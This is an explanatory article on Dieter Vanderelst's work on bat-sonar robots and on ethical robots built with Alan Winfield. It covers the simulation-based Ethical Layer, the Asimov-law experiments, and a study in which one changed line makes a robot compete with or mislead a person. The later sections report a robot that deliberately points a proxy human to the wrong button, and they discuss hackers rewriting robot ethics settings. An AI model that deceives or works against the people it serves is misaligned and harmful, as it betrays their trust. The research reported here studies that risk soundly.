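# Dieter Vanderelst on ethical robots and how they can be turned to harm

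## Who is Dieter Vanderelst, and what is an ethical robot?

Dieter Vanderelst is a researcher at the University of Cincinnati who studies bat sonar, robots and the ethics of robots. In his best-known work on robot ethics, he and the roboticist Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory developed a robot that simulates the results of its possible actions and carries out the one that best fits its ethical rules. They then showed that changing one line of its code makes the robot compete with a person or work against her. With other colleagues, he has since surveyed what people will allow a care robot to do when it helps look after patients or elderly people.

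Dieter Vanderelst took master's degrees in psychology at Ghent and artificial intelligence at Leuven, then a doctorate in biology at Antwerp (in 2012, according to the University of Cincinnati's staff directory). He went on to hold research fellowships at Antwerp and Bristol, and a post at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory working on ethics and verification (checking that an autonomous system will behave as its designers require). He is an associate professor at Cincinnati in the departments of biological sciences, electrical engineering and mechanical engineering.

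### Building an explanation to see whether it works

Vanderelst uses the same method to study bats and ethics. Watching an animal can suggest a mechanism for its behaviour, but watching alone may never settle whether that mechanism is enough to produce it. So he builds the mechanism into a robot and checks whether the behaviour appears.

A study from January 2026 is an example. The common big-eared bat uses echoes to pick insects off leaves in complete darkness. A smooth leaf reflects sound much as a mirror reflects light, so most of a call that strikes it at a slant bounces away from the bat. An insect on the leaf scatters some of the sound back. A bat calling at a slant could therefore tell an occupied leaf from an empty one by the loudness of the echo. Earlier experiments had found these bats calling from suitable angles, but nobody had explained how they get the angle right. A bat that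 had to work out the position and tilt of every leaf would spend most of its time on empty ones. Vanderelst said the team wanted to know whether the explanation was "actually sufficient to make the behavior work", in a remark reprinted in the University of Cincinnati's *A robot bat sheds light on how they hunt in the dark* (2026).

Vanderelst, Geipel and Peremans (2026), in *A robotic model of efficient prey finding in the gleaning bat*, mounted two sonar sensors on a robot arm and ran it along a track past five cardboard leaves, one of which held a 3D-printed dragonfly. The arm moved more or less at random until it received a strong enough echo. It then turned towards the side where the echo was louder, moved forward 2.5 centimetres and sent another pulse. Whenever the echo fell below a threshold, the arm went back to moving at random. "The robot doesn't have to know what a leaf is", Vanderelst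 says in the University of Cincinnati's *How do bats tell insects from leaves?*; it only has to steer so that the signal gets louder.

Over 150 trials the robot stopped at 147 of the 150 occupied leaves and at 107 of the 600 empty ones. It passed every empty leaf when the leaves tilted back by 10, 20 or 30 degrees, but it made false stops when they stood upright, leaned forward or tilted back by 40 degrees. The leaf in the earlier experiments with live bats tilted back by about 23 degrees, within the range where the robot made no false stops. So the mechanism is enough to tell occupied leaves from empty ones, but only at certain leaf angles. Vanderelst and colleagues say only that their result makes it more plausible that bats use this mechanism. They propose testing the model by fitting bats with microphones to see whether they break off an approach when the echo grows weak, as it predicts.

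With the ethical robots, Vanderelst and Winfield asked the same sort of question about a different behaviour: what does a machine need in order to keep a person out of danger? The approach they tried depends on a model of the robot's surroundings, which the robot bat does without. Everyone agrees on what counts as finding a dragonfly in the bat work, but it is much less clear what a machine has to do before anyone should call it ethical.

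### Safe robots and ethical robots

Researchers in machine ethics try to build machines that can take ethical considerations into account when they act. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from the philosopher James Moor, whose *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) sorts machines by the role ethics plays in how they work. An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions do good or harm, intended or not, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has safety or security designed into it, as a cash machine does when it checks the customer's funds and limits daily withdrawals. An explicit ethical agent has general ethical principles, applies them to varied situations and can find a reasonable resolution when they conflict. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about something) and free will, and the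 prime example is a normal adult human. Moor thought that full agents might never exist and that stopping at implicit ones would mean being "content with too little", so he wanted the field to aim for explicit agents.

An ordinary safe robot is in the same category as a cash machine. It will stop before it runs into someone, but it won't act to keep her from walking into a hole. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, argue that intelligent autonomous robots should be explicitly ethical, able to choose actions that prevent harm and to justify them. They built something more modest than Moor's explicit agent. An ethical robot in their sense checks its possible actions against explicit ethical rules before acting, and the term does not imply that it understands morality.

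The earlier designs that Vanderelst and Winfield cite, including those of the roboticist Ronald Arkin and the AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord, use a logical reasoning program to verify whether the robot's behaviour satisfies a set of ethical constraints laid down in advance. Arkin put this check in a governor, a separate layer that checks the actions proposed by the rest of the controller before the robot moves. Vanderelst and Winfield kept the governor, which they call the Ethical Layer, but made it simulate each proposed action and evaluate the predicted outcome.

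Simulation suits consequentialism, the family of ethical theories that judge an action by its results, because a simulator predicts results. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?*, Winfield argues that engineers can estimate consequences, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot that acts from duty or virtue. A simulation that can predict where everyone will be standing in ten seconds will not show that somebody has broken a promise. Vanderelst and Winfield add that consequentialist thinking is implicit in a conception of morality that many cultures share, which makes it a reasonable place to start.

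A robot that uses a simulator still needs rules written by a person, so the contrast with logic is easy to overstate. The simulator can predict that a woman will fall into a hole, but a rule has to specify that her fall is bad and that it matters more than damage to the robot.

### Thinking as rehearsal

The idea of putting a simulator at the centre came from psychology. According to neuroscientist Germund Hesslow's simulation theory of cognition, thinking consists of covertly rehearsing actions and their perceived results, using the same brain systems as real action. Someone wondering whether a full tray will go through a doorway starts the movement in her head without moving her arms. Through learned associations, this covert action calls up something like the sight and feel of the tray meeting the door frame. That imagined perception prompts another covert action, perhaps turning sideways,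 and the chain continues without her ever having to state the problem in abstract symbols.

Vanderelst and Winfield take this as a reason to prefer simulation to logic, since the evidence they cite suggests that human minds do not work by applying rules to abstract symbols. This is not a very strong engineering argument, because how people think does not settle how a robot should compute. They also concede that little is known from cognitive science about how mental simulation works. The theory gave them the general plan for their simulator, but they worked out most of the detail by analysing what the robot would need.

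The capacity they wanted already had a name in robotics. Hugo Marques and Owen Holland had called it functional imagination. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, quotes their definition, under which a robot has functional imagination if it can try out its actions internally, predict what it would sense as a result, and "extract behavioral benefits from doing so". By the last part of this definition, a simulator that had no effect on what the robot did next would not qualify.

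Choosing an action is one use for functional imagination. Vanderelst and Winfield also tried it on imitation, where the trouble is to know which parts of a demonstration are worth copying. Infants manage this rather well. Fourteen-month-olds who have watched an adult switch on a lamp with her head will do the same, but if the adult's hands were occupied they tend to use their own hands, as though the head had been a makeshift. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *Rational imitation for robots*, turned this into a calculation. The watching robot plans its own way to the demonstrator's final position, under the same physical constraints, and compares costs:

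ΔE = |Ê(o) − Ê(a)| × S(o)

Here Ê(o) is the estimated energy cost of the observed behaviour, Ê(a) is the estimated cost of the robot's own plan, and S(o) is a weight for how noticeable the behaviour was, which they fixed at 1. If ΔE is below a threshold, the final position alone explains what the demonstrator did, and the robot goes there. Otherwise, the robot adds a point from the observed path as a subgoal and plans again, repeating this until ΔE falls below the threshold. Winfield reviews tests with two humanoid robots in which the imitator copied a detour if the demonstrator had taken it despite having a clear direct path, but went straight to the goal if an obstacle had forced the detour.

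### The robot with a consequence engine

The ethical robots developed directly from a machine that Winfield built with two other colleagues. He calls the simulator inside such a robot a consequence engine, because it predicts what each possible action would lead to. In *Robots with Internal Models*, Winfield (2014) compares a robot with this simulator to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls a Popperian creature, which tries out actions in an internal model and discards the bad ones. Dennett's Skinnerian creature has to try actions in the world and learn from the results, which is a dangerous way to learn about hazards such as holes in the ground.

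*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) begins with a test case in which a robot and a human are both heading for a hole in the ground. The robot has four possible actions, and its consequence engine rates how dangerous each would be for the robot and for the human, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
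| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot and human collide |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |

Under their ethical rule, if the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that leaves the human in least danger. In the table the human's ratings differ, so the robot goes ahead right and collides with her. Whenever her ratings differ at all, the robot disregards its own safety and would accept a large risk to itself for a small gain in hers. If she is going to fall in whatever the robot does, her ratings are all equal, so the robot protects itself.

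They ran the experiment with e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. The ethical robot had the consequence engine. Another robot was a proxy human, which avoided obstacles but could not detect the hole. A camera system tracked the robots and sent their positions to the ethical robot. The simulator ran on a laptop at about 600 times real time, and the engine refreshed every half second, so it could simulate about 300 seconds of events per cycle. Each simulation covered ten seconds, so the robot could compare about 30 actions each time.

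Alone in the arena, the ethical robot avoided the hole on every run. Whenever another robot acting as a proxy human headed for the hole, the ethical robot left its course and cut in front, triggering the other robot's collision avoidance and turning it away. Winfield and colleagues rightly present this as a proof of principle. The ethical robot could not respond to changes in its environment, because they had programmed its world model in advance, and its predictions always had the proxy human moving in a straight line at a constant speed. They had also added a term to the scoring that drew the robot towards anyone in danger. They report that this term was not strictly necessary but made the robot react significantly faster.

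Then they added a second proxy human, at the same distance from the hole as the first. Winfield reports in his blog post *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014) that in 33 runs the robot rescued one proxy human 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, although it clearly had time to rescue one. The engine kept no memory of the rescue under way from one cycle to the next, so the robot would set off towards one proxy human, switch to the other and arrive too late for both. Most of the successes happened because small random differences in starting position and timing sometimes led the engine to register one danger before the other.

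Winfield and his colleagues could have added a rule for choosing whom to rescue, but decided against it because they considered such a rule a matter for ethicists, not engineers. They are right about any rule that ranks one person above another, but this is a less convincing reason for leaving the robot as it was. Picking at random and keeping to that choice would not require a judgment about whose life matters more, and a robot programmed this way should have rescued at least one of the two nearly every time. The robot also falls short of Moor's explicit ethical agent, which can find a reasonable resolution when its principles conflict. Winfield and his colleagues claim only that their robot is "minimally ethical", and say that an ethicist might well not accept it as ethical in any formal sense.

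## How does the robot check its actions against ethical rules?

Winfield's 2014 experiments used small wheeled robots, which represent people poorly. The project then moved to the NAO, a humanoid robot about 60 centimetres tall. The two robots have almost nothing in common, so Vanderelst rebuilt the whole consequence engine, as Winfield (2015) reports in *Towards ethical robots*. Vanderelst and Winfield published the result online in 2017 and in print in May 2018. They presented it as a general design, the Ethical Layer, which engineers could add to any robot's existing controller.

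### From a proposed action to a single number

Most robot controllers fit a scheme with three levels. The top level sets a goal, such as delivering a package to room 221. The middle level breaks the goal into tasks, such as following a corridor and opening a door, and the lowest level turns each task into movements of the robot's joints. The Ethical Layer is a fourth level that checks what the other three propose before the robot does it. It works in a loop:

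1. The controller proposes several alternative actions.
2. The Simulation Module takes the present state of the robot, the human and the surroundings and predicts what each action would lead to. For this it needs a model of the robot's own controller, a model of the human and a model of the world.
3. The Evaluation Module combines the predicted results for the robot and the human into one number, the desirability value.
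4. The layer enforces the action with the highest value if it leads the next best by at least 0.2. This margin stops the robot from changing course over differences that are only noise.

The simulator contains a model of the controller, so it can predict which tasks and movements a goal would involve. The layer could therefore reject the delivery to room 221 because opening the door would hurt someone. The experiments tested a much simpler decision about where in a room the robot should walk.

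Vanderelst and Winfield give engineering reasons for checking the robot's actions in a separate layer. They concede that people probably make ethical decisions with the same mental machinery as other decisions, so psychology gives no reason to separate them. The layer is a fail-safe that makes a last check before the robot moves, and engineers can inspect and verify it without analysing the rest of the robot. An earlier version of the paper, *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016), adds that manufacturers could use one standard layer on many robots, that users could exchange one set of rules for another, and that the layer's data could help to explain a failure afterwards. Vanderelst and Winfield also argue that a robot should be able to justify its actions, and the earlier version describes an interpretation module that would explain the robot's choices to an untrained user. They did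 not build this module, so the robot in the experiments could not explain its choices.

### Four experiments with Asimov's laws

Vanderelst and Winfield used the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction as the rules in the Evaluation Module. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law. It must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two laws. Unlike general theories such as utilitarianism, the laws are about how robots should treat humans, and their strict order makes them easy to test. Critics had already objected that the laws can conflict, for instance when two people are in danger and the robot can save only one. Vanderelst and Winfield give the laws no special status and do not expect them to suit all, "if any", practical applications.

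The experimenters used two NAO robots, one with the Ethical Layer and one as the proxy human, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. The possible destinations were two small tables, A and B, one of which the experimenters designated as dangerous. Four overhead cameras tracked the robots 30 times a second, and the layer ran about once a second. Both robots stopped automatically if they came within half a metre of each other, so the ethical robot could protect the proxy human by getting in its way. The ethical robot was also faster, moving at up to 8 centimetres a second against the proxy human's 3.

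The proxy human turned its head towards its destination, which let the ethical robot infer where it was going. The controller generated up to five possible destinations for the ethical robot: the two tables and three points along the proxy human's predicted path. It dropped any that the ethical robot could not reach before the proxy human. If the proxy human was standing still, the only options were the two tables.

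In the first experiment, on self-preservation, the ethical robot set out for B, the dangerous table, while the proxy human stood still and gave no order. The layer sent the robot to A instead. (The paper once calls B the safe place by mistake.) The second experiment, on obedience, was the same except that the proxy human said "Go to location B". The robot went to B despite the danger.

In the third experiment, on human safety, A was the dangerous table, and the proxy human walked towards it while the ethical robot was heading for B. The ethical robot left its course and blocked the proxy human's way, coming closer to the danger than the proxy human did. Once the proxy human had stopped, the ethical robot went on to B. The fourth experiment added an order to go to B. The ethical robot interrupted the order, stopped the proxy human and then went to B.

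Vanderelst and Winfield used the same code in every experiment and changed only the robots' goals, the order given and which table was dangerous, so a single set of rules produced all four behaviours. The fourth experiment is a mild test of disobedience, because the robot only had to delay following the order for a short time and nobody ordered it to let the proxy human walk into danger.

### The printed formula does not produce the fourth result

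The layer scores the safety of each robot from its predicted final distance d, in metres, from the dangerous table:

safety = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(d − 0.25)))

The score is about 0.08 at the table, 0.5 at 25 centimetres and 0.92 at half a metre. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the constants 10 and 0.25 arbitrarily and report that other values gave similar results. The layer treats the human as safe if the score is above 0.75, which it is beyond about 36 centimetres.

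Let H be the predicted safety of the human and R that of the robot. Let O be 1 if the action carries out an order, −1 if it disregards one and 0 if there is no order. If H is 0.75 or less, the desirability value D equals H, so only the human's safety counts. If H is above 0.75, the formula adds R and O and applies a constant of 0.75. Subtracting the constant gives D = R + O − 0.75, while using it as a weight on orders gives D = R + 0.75 × O. The table shows D under both versions, with R set to 1 for a robot far from danger.

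| Experiment | What the robot did | Value if 0.75 is subtracted | Value if 0.75 is a weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Went to A, the safe table | 0.25, against −0.67 for B | 1.00, against 0.08 for B |
| Obedience | Went to B, as ordered | 0.33, against −0.75 for A | 0.83, against 0.25 for A |
| Human safety | Blocked the proxy human | At most 0.25, against 0.08 for going to B | At most 1.00, against 0.08 for going to B |
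| Safety against an order | Blocked the proxy human | At most −0.75, against 0.08 for going to B | At most 0.25, against 0.08 for going to B |

In the fourth experiment, if the ethical robot obeys and goes to B, the proxy human reaches the danger, and H and D are both 0.08. If the ethical robot blocks the path, the proxy human stops at least about half a metre from the danger and H is at least 0.92, but O is −1 because the robot has disregarded an order. With subtraction, the rescue scores −0.75 at best, so under the formula, the robot should let the proxy human walk into danger. With the constant as a weight, the rescue scores up to 0.25, which beats obeying by at most 0.17, less than the 0.2 the layer requires. Either way, the formula does not produce the rescue that Vanderelst and Winfield report. With subtraction, it does not produce the rescue in the third experiment either.

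Because the two halves of the formula use different scales, an action that leaves the human in danger can score as much as 0.75, far more than one that makes her safe but breaks an order. For example, with an order in force, leaving her 30 centimetres from the danger would score 0.62, while a rescue that broke the order would score at most 0.25.

The 2016 version has a simpler rule that works. An option's value is R + H if the human is safe and has given no order, and H alone otherwise. The layer intervenes when the best and worst options differ by more than 0.2. In the fourth experiment, the rescue scores at least 0.92 and going to B scores 0.08, so the robot blocks the path. After the proxy human stops, its safety no longer depends on what the robot does, so the difference falls to zero and the robot carries on with its order. Comparing the best option with the worst also avoids a problem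 in the later version, where two equally good places to block the path would leave neither with a higher score than the other.

The robots probably ran something close to the 2016 rule, and the later formula probably misdescribes it. Readers could check this in the code, which Vanderelst and Winfield published with their data. The experimental results still hold, because the robot did block the proxy human. But the mismatch shows that putting the ethics in a separate layer is not enough to make them easy to check, even when the formula is only two lines long.

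### What the robot had to know in advance

The layer's predictions depend on four assumptions about the human: she walks straight to her goal, she stops when the robot is within half a metre, she is less safe the closer she is to the danger, and she prefers the robot to follow her orders. The first two were true because the experimenters had programmed the proxy human to move that way, but a real person might walk round the robot.

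Vanderelst and Winfield say that the model of the human may be the hardest part of the layer to build, but that it only has to be as complex as the robot's job requires. They point to a shopping assistant that predicts when to approach a customer and a nursing robot that estimates a patient's comfort while lifting her. This is reasonable for a robot with one narrow job, but it means someone has to write and test a new model for each job.

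In 2016 Vanderelst and Winfield argued that simulation spares designers from listing every hazard in advance, because the robot can model hazards as they arise. The experiments did not test this, since the only hazard was a table that the experimenters had already marked as dangerous. The small number of options also made the robot's task easier. Vanderelst and Winfield defend it with evidence that people weigh no more than two or three strategies at a time, but people are also good at thinking of the right two or three, whereas the programmers chose the robot's options for it.

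The link to cognitive science is also loose. Vanderelst and Winfield suggest that a robot could simulate a person's emotions, but their simulator contains nothing like an emotion except the preference for obeyed orders. They describe the Simulation Module as ad hoc and claim only that it is a minimal form of functional imagination.

In a further experiment, reported in the 2016 version, Vanderelst and Winfield got a result they had not foreseen. They sent two proxy humans towards two dangerous tables, left the layer unaltered and scored each action by the sum of the two humans' safety. The robot went to the slower human, who was further from danger, whereas a sensible rescuer would first stop the one closest to danger and then try to stop the other. In ten more runs with both humans set to the same speed, the robot went to whichever happened to be slower because of noise. The layer scores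 one action at a time, so it cannot score a plan to save one human and then the other.

Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that designers need formal verification, a mathematical proof that software meets its specification. This would help only in part, because a proof can show that the robot follows a written rule, but nobody had written one about whom to save first.

### Ordered rules in place of a score

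In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Winfield and three other colleagues, including Bremner and Dennis, keep the simulator but drop the desirability value. They object that a single score is hard for people to understand and hard to verify, because the range of possible numbers makes the search space enormous.

Their robot compares options one law at a time. It first compares how far each option keeps the human from danger. Only if two options are equally acceptable does it compare how well they carry out an order, and only after that how safe they are for the robot. Thresholds define what is acceptable. In most of the experiments, 1.5 metres from the danger counts as safe enough. The need to obey an order can never outweigh a rescue, so the fault in the 2017 formula cannot occur.

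They also added a planner, because a layer that can only reject the controller's options will not save anyone unless one of those options is a rescue. Vanderelst and Winfield had made the controller list points on the human's path, which was practical only because the arena was so simple. The new planner, which is part of the layer, generates such points only when all the controller's options would leave the human too close to danger. An "ethical black box" records the options, the measurements and each comparison, so that an investigator can reconstruct why the robot acted as it did.

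Bremner and colleagues repeated the four experiments with NAO robots and got the behaviour the laws require, though they present only one trial of each. The simulator's estimates of the robots' walking times were inaccurate, so the ethical robot arrived from the side and not at the point it had planned, but frequent replanning compensated for the error. In a fifth experiment, they added a rule that favours places where the robot would wait longer for the human. The robot then met the proxy human directly on its path, but much closer to the danger.

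The researchers used a model checker, a program that runs through every possible combination of inputs to the decision rules. With two options, it confirmed each of the three laws in under a minute. With three options, they gave up after a week. They then assumed that the comparisons are consistent (if the first option beats the second and the second beats the third, the first beats the third), and the checks finished in about three days each, covering 1.7 million states. They argue that three options are enough because the planner generates three, but in the rescue experiments the robot chose among five.

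Bremner and colleagues proved that the robot chooses correctly given its beliefs. If it has misjudged where the human is going, it can obey every law and still let her come to harm. They say that no one can show that a robot will always do the right thing in an unpredictable world, only that "its actions are taken for the right reasons". They also admit that their planner relies on a rule of thumb that would not work in other settings.

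Vanderelst and Winfield had proposed simulation as an alternative or addition to the logic-based approach to robot ethics. The later robot uses simulation to predict the results of its actions and logic to judge them. This seems better, because simulation is good at predicting outcomes, but the 2017 formula shows how easily a hand-made score can rank them wrongly.

### Robots that learn to predict

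As of July 2025, no ethical robots were in real-world use, and Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, thought it unlikely that any would be for some years. But predicting consequences before acting has become more common in robotics. Many research robots now have a world model, a neural network trained on data to predict the results of an action. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes systems that use these predictions to rank possible actions or reject unsafe ones.

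One of these systems looks a lot like the Ethical Layer. In *WAtcher*, Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a robot arm controller that proposes a short series of movements and generates images of the likely result. A detachable module, which can be used with other controllers, calculates a risk score between 0 and 1 from the images, the robot's position and the proposed movements. If the risk is too high, the arm backs off a little and tries again. The check takes 32 milliseconds. In 60 staged hazardous runs on a real arm, it cut accidents from 43 to 6. Without the predicted images there were 13 accidents, so the images accounted for part of the reduction.

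The risk module learned to score risk from about 25,000 labelled examples. The predicted images come from the controller's own video model, which learned separately by imitating a larger one, so nobody had to write a model of each scene by hand. People still decided what counted as a hazard, such as contact between a knife and someone's hand, or anything sharp less than 5 centimetres from a model animal. The module is also less reliable on unfamiliar tasks. Shan and colleagues report that its average success rate at spotting hazards and passing safe movements was 92.1% on new examples in general but 75.9% on four tasks that were not in its training data. The module can only veto movements and will not make the arm step in when a person is about to hurt herself, so the robot is safe but not ethical by the standard of the Asimov experiments.

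*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, illustrates a danger of learned predictions with a robot that loses track of a hidden obstacle, predicts a clear path and chooses it. The survey also warns that a system that picks the action with the best predicted outcome tends to favour actions whose results its model predicts too optimistically. An Ethical Layer with a learned simulator would have the same problem, since it too picks the action with the highest score.

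Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, point out that researchers usually judge a world model by its overall accuracy or by whether the robot completes its task. Neither shows whether the model correctly predicts what would change if the robot acted differently, and a robot needs that prediction to compare ways of helping someone. They trained one model on successful demonstrations and another on demonstrations with random variations in the actions. The two were about equally accurate at predicting what would happen next, but the second was about 16% better at predicting the effect of a changed action when pushing a cube and 48% better when inserting a peg. Their test has to restart each scene from exactly the same state, so for now it works only in simulation.

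## Can one changed line turn an ethical robot against its user, and what follows?

A robot that can predict how its actions will affect a person can use those predictions to harm her as well as help her. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) showed this with a robot that helped, competed with or misled a proxy human, depending on one line of its code. They ended the paper doubting whether anyone should put ethical decision-making into driverless cars and other robots whose failure could kill.

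### The shell game

In a shell game, a player bets on which cup hides a ball, usually against a swindler. Vanderelst and Winfield imagine a player with a robotic assistant, Walter, whose X-ray vision reveals the ball. Walter points out the correct cup and stops her when she is about to pick the wrong one. Besides seeing the ball, Walter has to predict that she will follow its advice, and its program has to represent that she would rather win money than lose it.

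In the laboratory version, two large buttons on the arena floor replaced the cups, and a robot pressed a button by walking onto it. The experimenters told one NAO robot, the assistant, which button was correct. The other NAO, the proxy human, did not have this information and set off towards one of the buttons. The assistant kept comparing five actions: doing nothing, walking to the left or right button, and pointing to the left or right button.

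The assistant's simulator used the proxy human's direction of movement to infer which button it was heading for. It then projected both robots' paths, allowing for their automatic stop at half a metre. If the assistant pointed to a button, the simulator assumed that the proxy human would believe it and change course. This assumption was bound to be correct because Vanderelst and Winfield had programmed the proxy human to go wherever the assistant pointed.

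They reused the safety formula from the Ethical Layer, now applied to the distance from the wrong button. A robot on the wrong button scores about 0.08 and a robot on the correct one scores close to 1. Let H be the proxy human's predicted score and R the assistant's own. The line that Vanderelst and Winfield changed is the one that sets the desirability value D:

- Ethical robot: D = H
- Competitive robot: D = R
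- Aggressive robot: D = −H

The layer picks the action with the highest D, using the 2016 rule that compares the best option with the worst. The table shows the case where the proxy human is heading for the wrong button, assuming the assistant could reach either button first.

| Assistant's action | Where the proxy human ends up | D, ethical | D, competitive | D, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
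| Do nothing | Wrong button | 0.08 | Just under 1 | −0.08 |
| Walk to the correct button | Wrong button | 0.08 | 1 | −0.08 |
| Walk to the wrong button | Half a metre short of the wrong button | 0.92 | 0.08 | −0.92 |
| Point to the correct button | Correct button | 1 | Just under 1 | −1 |
| Point to the wrong button | Wrong button | 0.08 | Just under 1 | −0.08 |

When the proxy human started towards the wrong button, the ethical robot pointed to the correct one, and the proxy human changed course. The competitive robot walked to the correct button and left the proxy human to make its mistake. The aggressive robot did nothing, since the proxy human was already on its way to losing. When the proxy human started towards the correct button, the ethical robot left it alone, the competitive robot got there first and blocked it, and the aggressive robot sent it to the wrong button by pointing there.

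Vanderelst and Winfield show only three runs of each of these six combinations, but more would add little because the behaviour follows so directly from the code. The scoring is cruder than the results suggest. Three actions tie at −0.08 for the aggressive robot, and the formula does not favour doing nothing over walking to the correct button. The competitive robot's choice is also nearly a tie, because the formula rewards distance from the wrong button, not arrival at the correct one. A robot standing a metre from the wrong button already scores 0.999. Under the 2017 rule, which compares the best action with the next best, the competitive robot would have stayed where it was.

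The proxy human's obedience matters more. A real player who lost her money twice on Walter's advice would probably stop taking it, so the experiment cannot show how much damage a misleading robot would do. The same weakness limits it as evidence that the ethical robot would help anyone. The competitive robot depends less on trust, since it only has to reach the button first.

### Why helping and harming need the same knowledge

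Negating a score obviously reverses the behaviour it controls, and Vanderelst and Winfield themselves call the result "hardly surprising". Their point is how much of the program stayed the same in all three robots, including the parts that generate actions and predict their results.

They argue from this that the problem is general. To protect a person, a robot has to predict what she will do, how she will respond to it and which outcomes are bad for her. Someone who wants to harm her effectively needs the same information, so an ethical robot already contains most of what an unethical one needs. As ethical robots improve, they will need to represent people's weaknesses, desires and emotions, and each improvement will give an unscrupulous person more to exploit.

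The argument is strongest for fraud and manipulation, such as the aggressive robot pointing to the wrong button, because a swindler has to understand his victim. It is much weaker for physical harm, because a heavy machine can injure someone without any model of her preferences.

### Three risks and the proposed remedies

Vanderelst and Winfield describe three ways an ethical robot could go wrong in practice. In one, a manufacturer builds in subtle unethical behaviour to exploit naive or vulnerable users or gain a market advantage. They compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015 and say that no technical measure would prevent it. They have some hope that the risk to a company's reputation would deter misconduct, and that ethical standards such as BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, would help. The Volkswagen case is not very encouraging about reputation,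 since the fear of exposure did not stop the company.

The robot might also have adjustable ethics settings, which a user or support engineer could set badly, by mistake or on purpose. Vanderelst and Winfield propose fixing the rules in the code and giving neither group access to them. This would give up exchangeable rules, which they had counted as an advantage of the Ethical Layer in 2016.

Vanderelst and Winfield consider hacking the most serious risk, because fixed rules don't protect against someone who can rewrite the code. In their worst case, an attacker changes the ethics settings of a whole fleet of driverless cars and turns them into weapons. They suggest encrypting the rules, or having the robot check them with a secure server and switch the rules off if the check fails. They do not think either measure would be enough, because a determined attacker might steal the keys. With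 the server check, a robot that failed for an innocent reason would also stop protecting anyone.

Since engineering cannot guarantee security, Vanderelst and Winfield turn to regulation and law. They insist that people are always responsible for a robot's behaviour, and note that proposals for responsible robotics had not yet led to binding codes of conduct. But they write that even with strong governance, the risks would "raise serious doubts" about putting ethical decisions into safety-critical robots.

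### How the conclusion changed between 2016 and 2018

The first version of the paper, *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), reports the same experiment and scoring rules but has a milder ending. Vanderelst and Winfield advocate ethical robots and ask for governance backed by legislation. Without it, they say, ethical robots will increase the risk of malpractice. They worry mainly about unscrupulous designers and mention hackers only in passing. The server check is stricter in this version, since a failure would disable the whole robot, not just its ethics.

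Winfield had changed his mind about ethical robots before. In 2011 he wrote that robots cannot be ethical. By November 2013 he believed that a minimally ethical robot was possible and that its benefits far outweighed the hazards (Robohub, *Ethical robots*, 2013). He already wondered whether such robots might open a Pandora's box, but his concern was that people might come to think robots had rights or responsibilities.

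In 2014 a BBC radio presenter asked Winfield whether being able to make an ethical robot meant that he could also make an unethical one. In Robohub's *The dark side of ethical robots* (2016), he writes that the answer is of course yes, but that he had not realised how easy it would be. He still thought that the benefits far outweighed the risks, and that driverless cars might leave no choice but to build ethical robots. He thought the solution was to make the ethics impossible to hack. Eighteen months later, in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), he wrote, "Now I'm not so sure." The title of his 2025 article, *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, suggests that he has not returned to his earlier view.

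Between 2016 and 2018, Vanderelst and Winfield added an analysis of risk but no new experiment. Their main new claim was that explicit ethics makes a robot "uniquely vulnerable" to attack because it concentrates the robot's behaviour in a few rules. The shell game does not test this claim because it does not include a robot without ethics for comparison.

### Is it the ethics that makes the robot easy to turn?

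Any machine that chooses its actions by one explicit goal, written in one place, can be reversed there, whether or not that goal is ethical. Vanderelst's robot bat, for example, turns towards the louder echo, and a programmer who reversed that comparison would have a bat that avoids insects and goes hungry. Reversing an ethical robot does a different kind of harm, because a robot whose goal was a person's welfare will then work against that person.

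It also matters that Vanderelst and Winfield chose to score outcomes, because a scale that identifies the best outcome for someone also identifies the worst. By contrast, if someone deletes a rule against deceiving people from a constraint-based design like Arkin's, the robot may deceive them when that helps with its task, but deception does not become its aim. Vanderelst and Winfield partly allow for this when they say that the difference between the robots is so small "in our implementation".

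Their claim that a robot without explicit ethics is far harder to turn into a weapon is doubtful, at least for their own example. A driverless car is dangerous because it is heavy and fast. Even without ethical rules, it has to predict where pedestrians will go to avoid them, so it already contains much of the knowledge that is supposed to make ethical robots dangerous.

Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, make a similar reply to the 2016 version. They argue that many machines that cannot reason ethically are also open to error and corruption, so leaving ethics out will not solve the problem, and adding it might make them more resilient. They do not say how. Perhaps a robot that checks every proposed action against its rules could reject a harmful command that an attacker had sent to the rest of the controller, but only if the attacker had not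 reached the rules as well.

Cave and colleagues still accept that ethical reasoning may be especially vulnerable, and say that this would be a strong reason not to build it. They also raise a danger that the shell game does not cover, which is that a corrupted machine able to give convincing ethical explanations might persuade people to accept what it does. This complicates Vanderelst and Winfield's earlier proposal that ethical robots should justify their choices to their users. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), a position paper that Cave and colleagues cite alongside the preprint, similarly warns that people can build machines to behave unethically or induce them to do so, deliberately or by accident.

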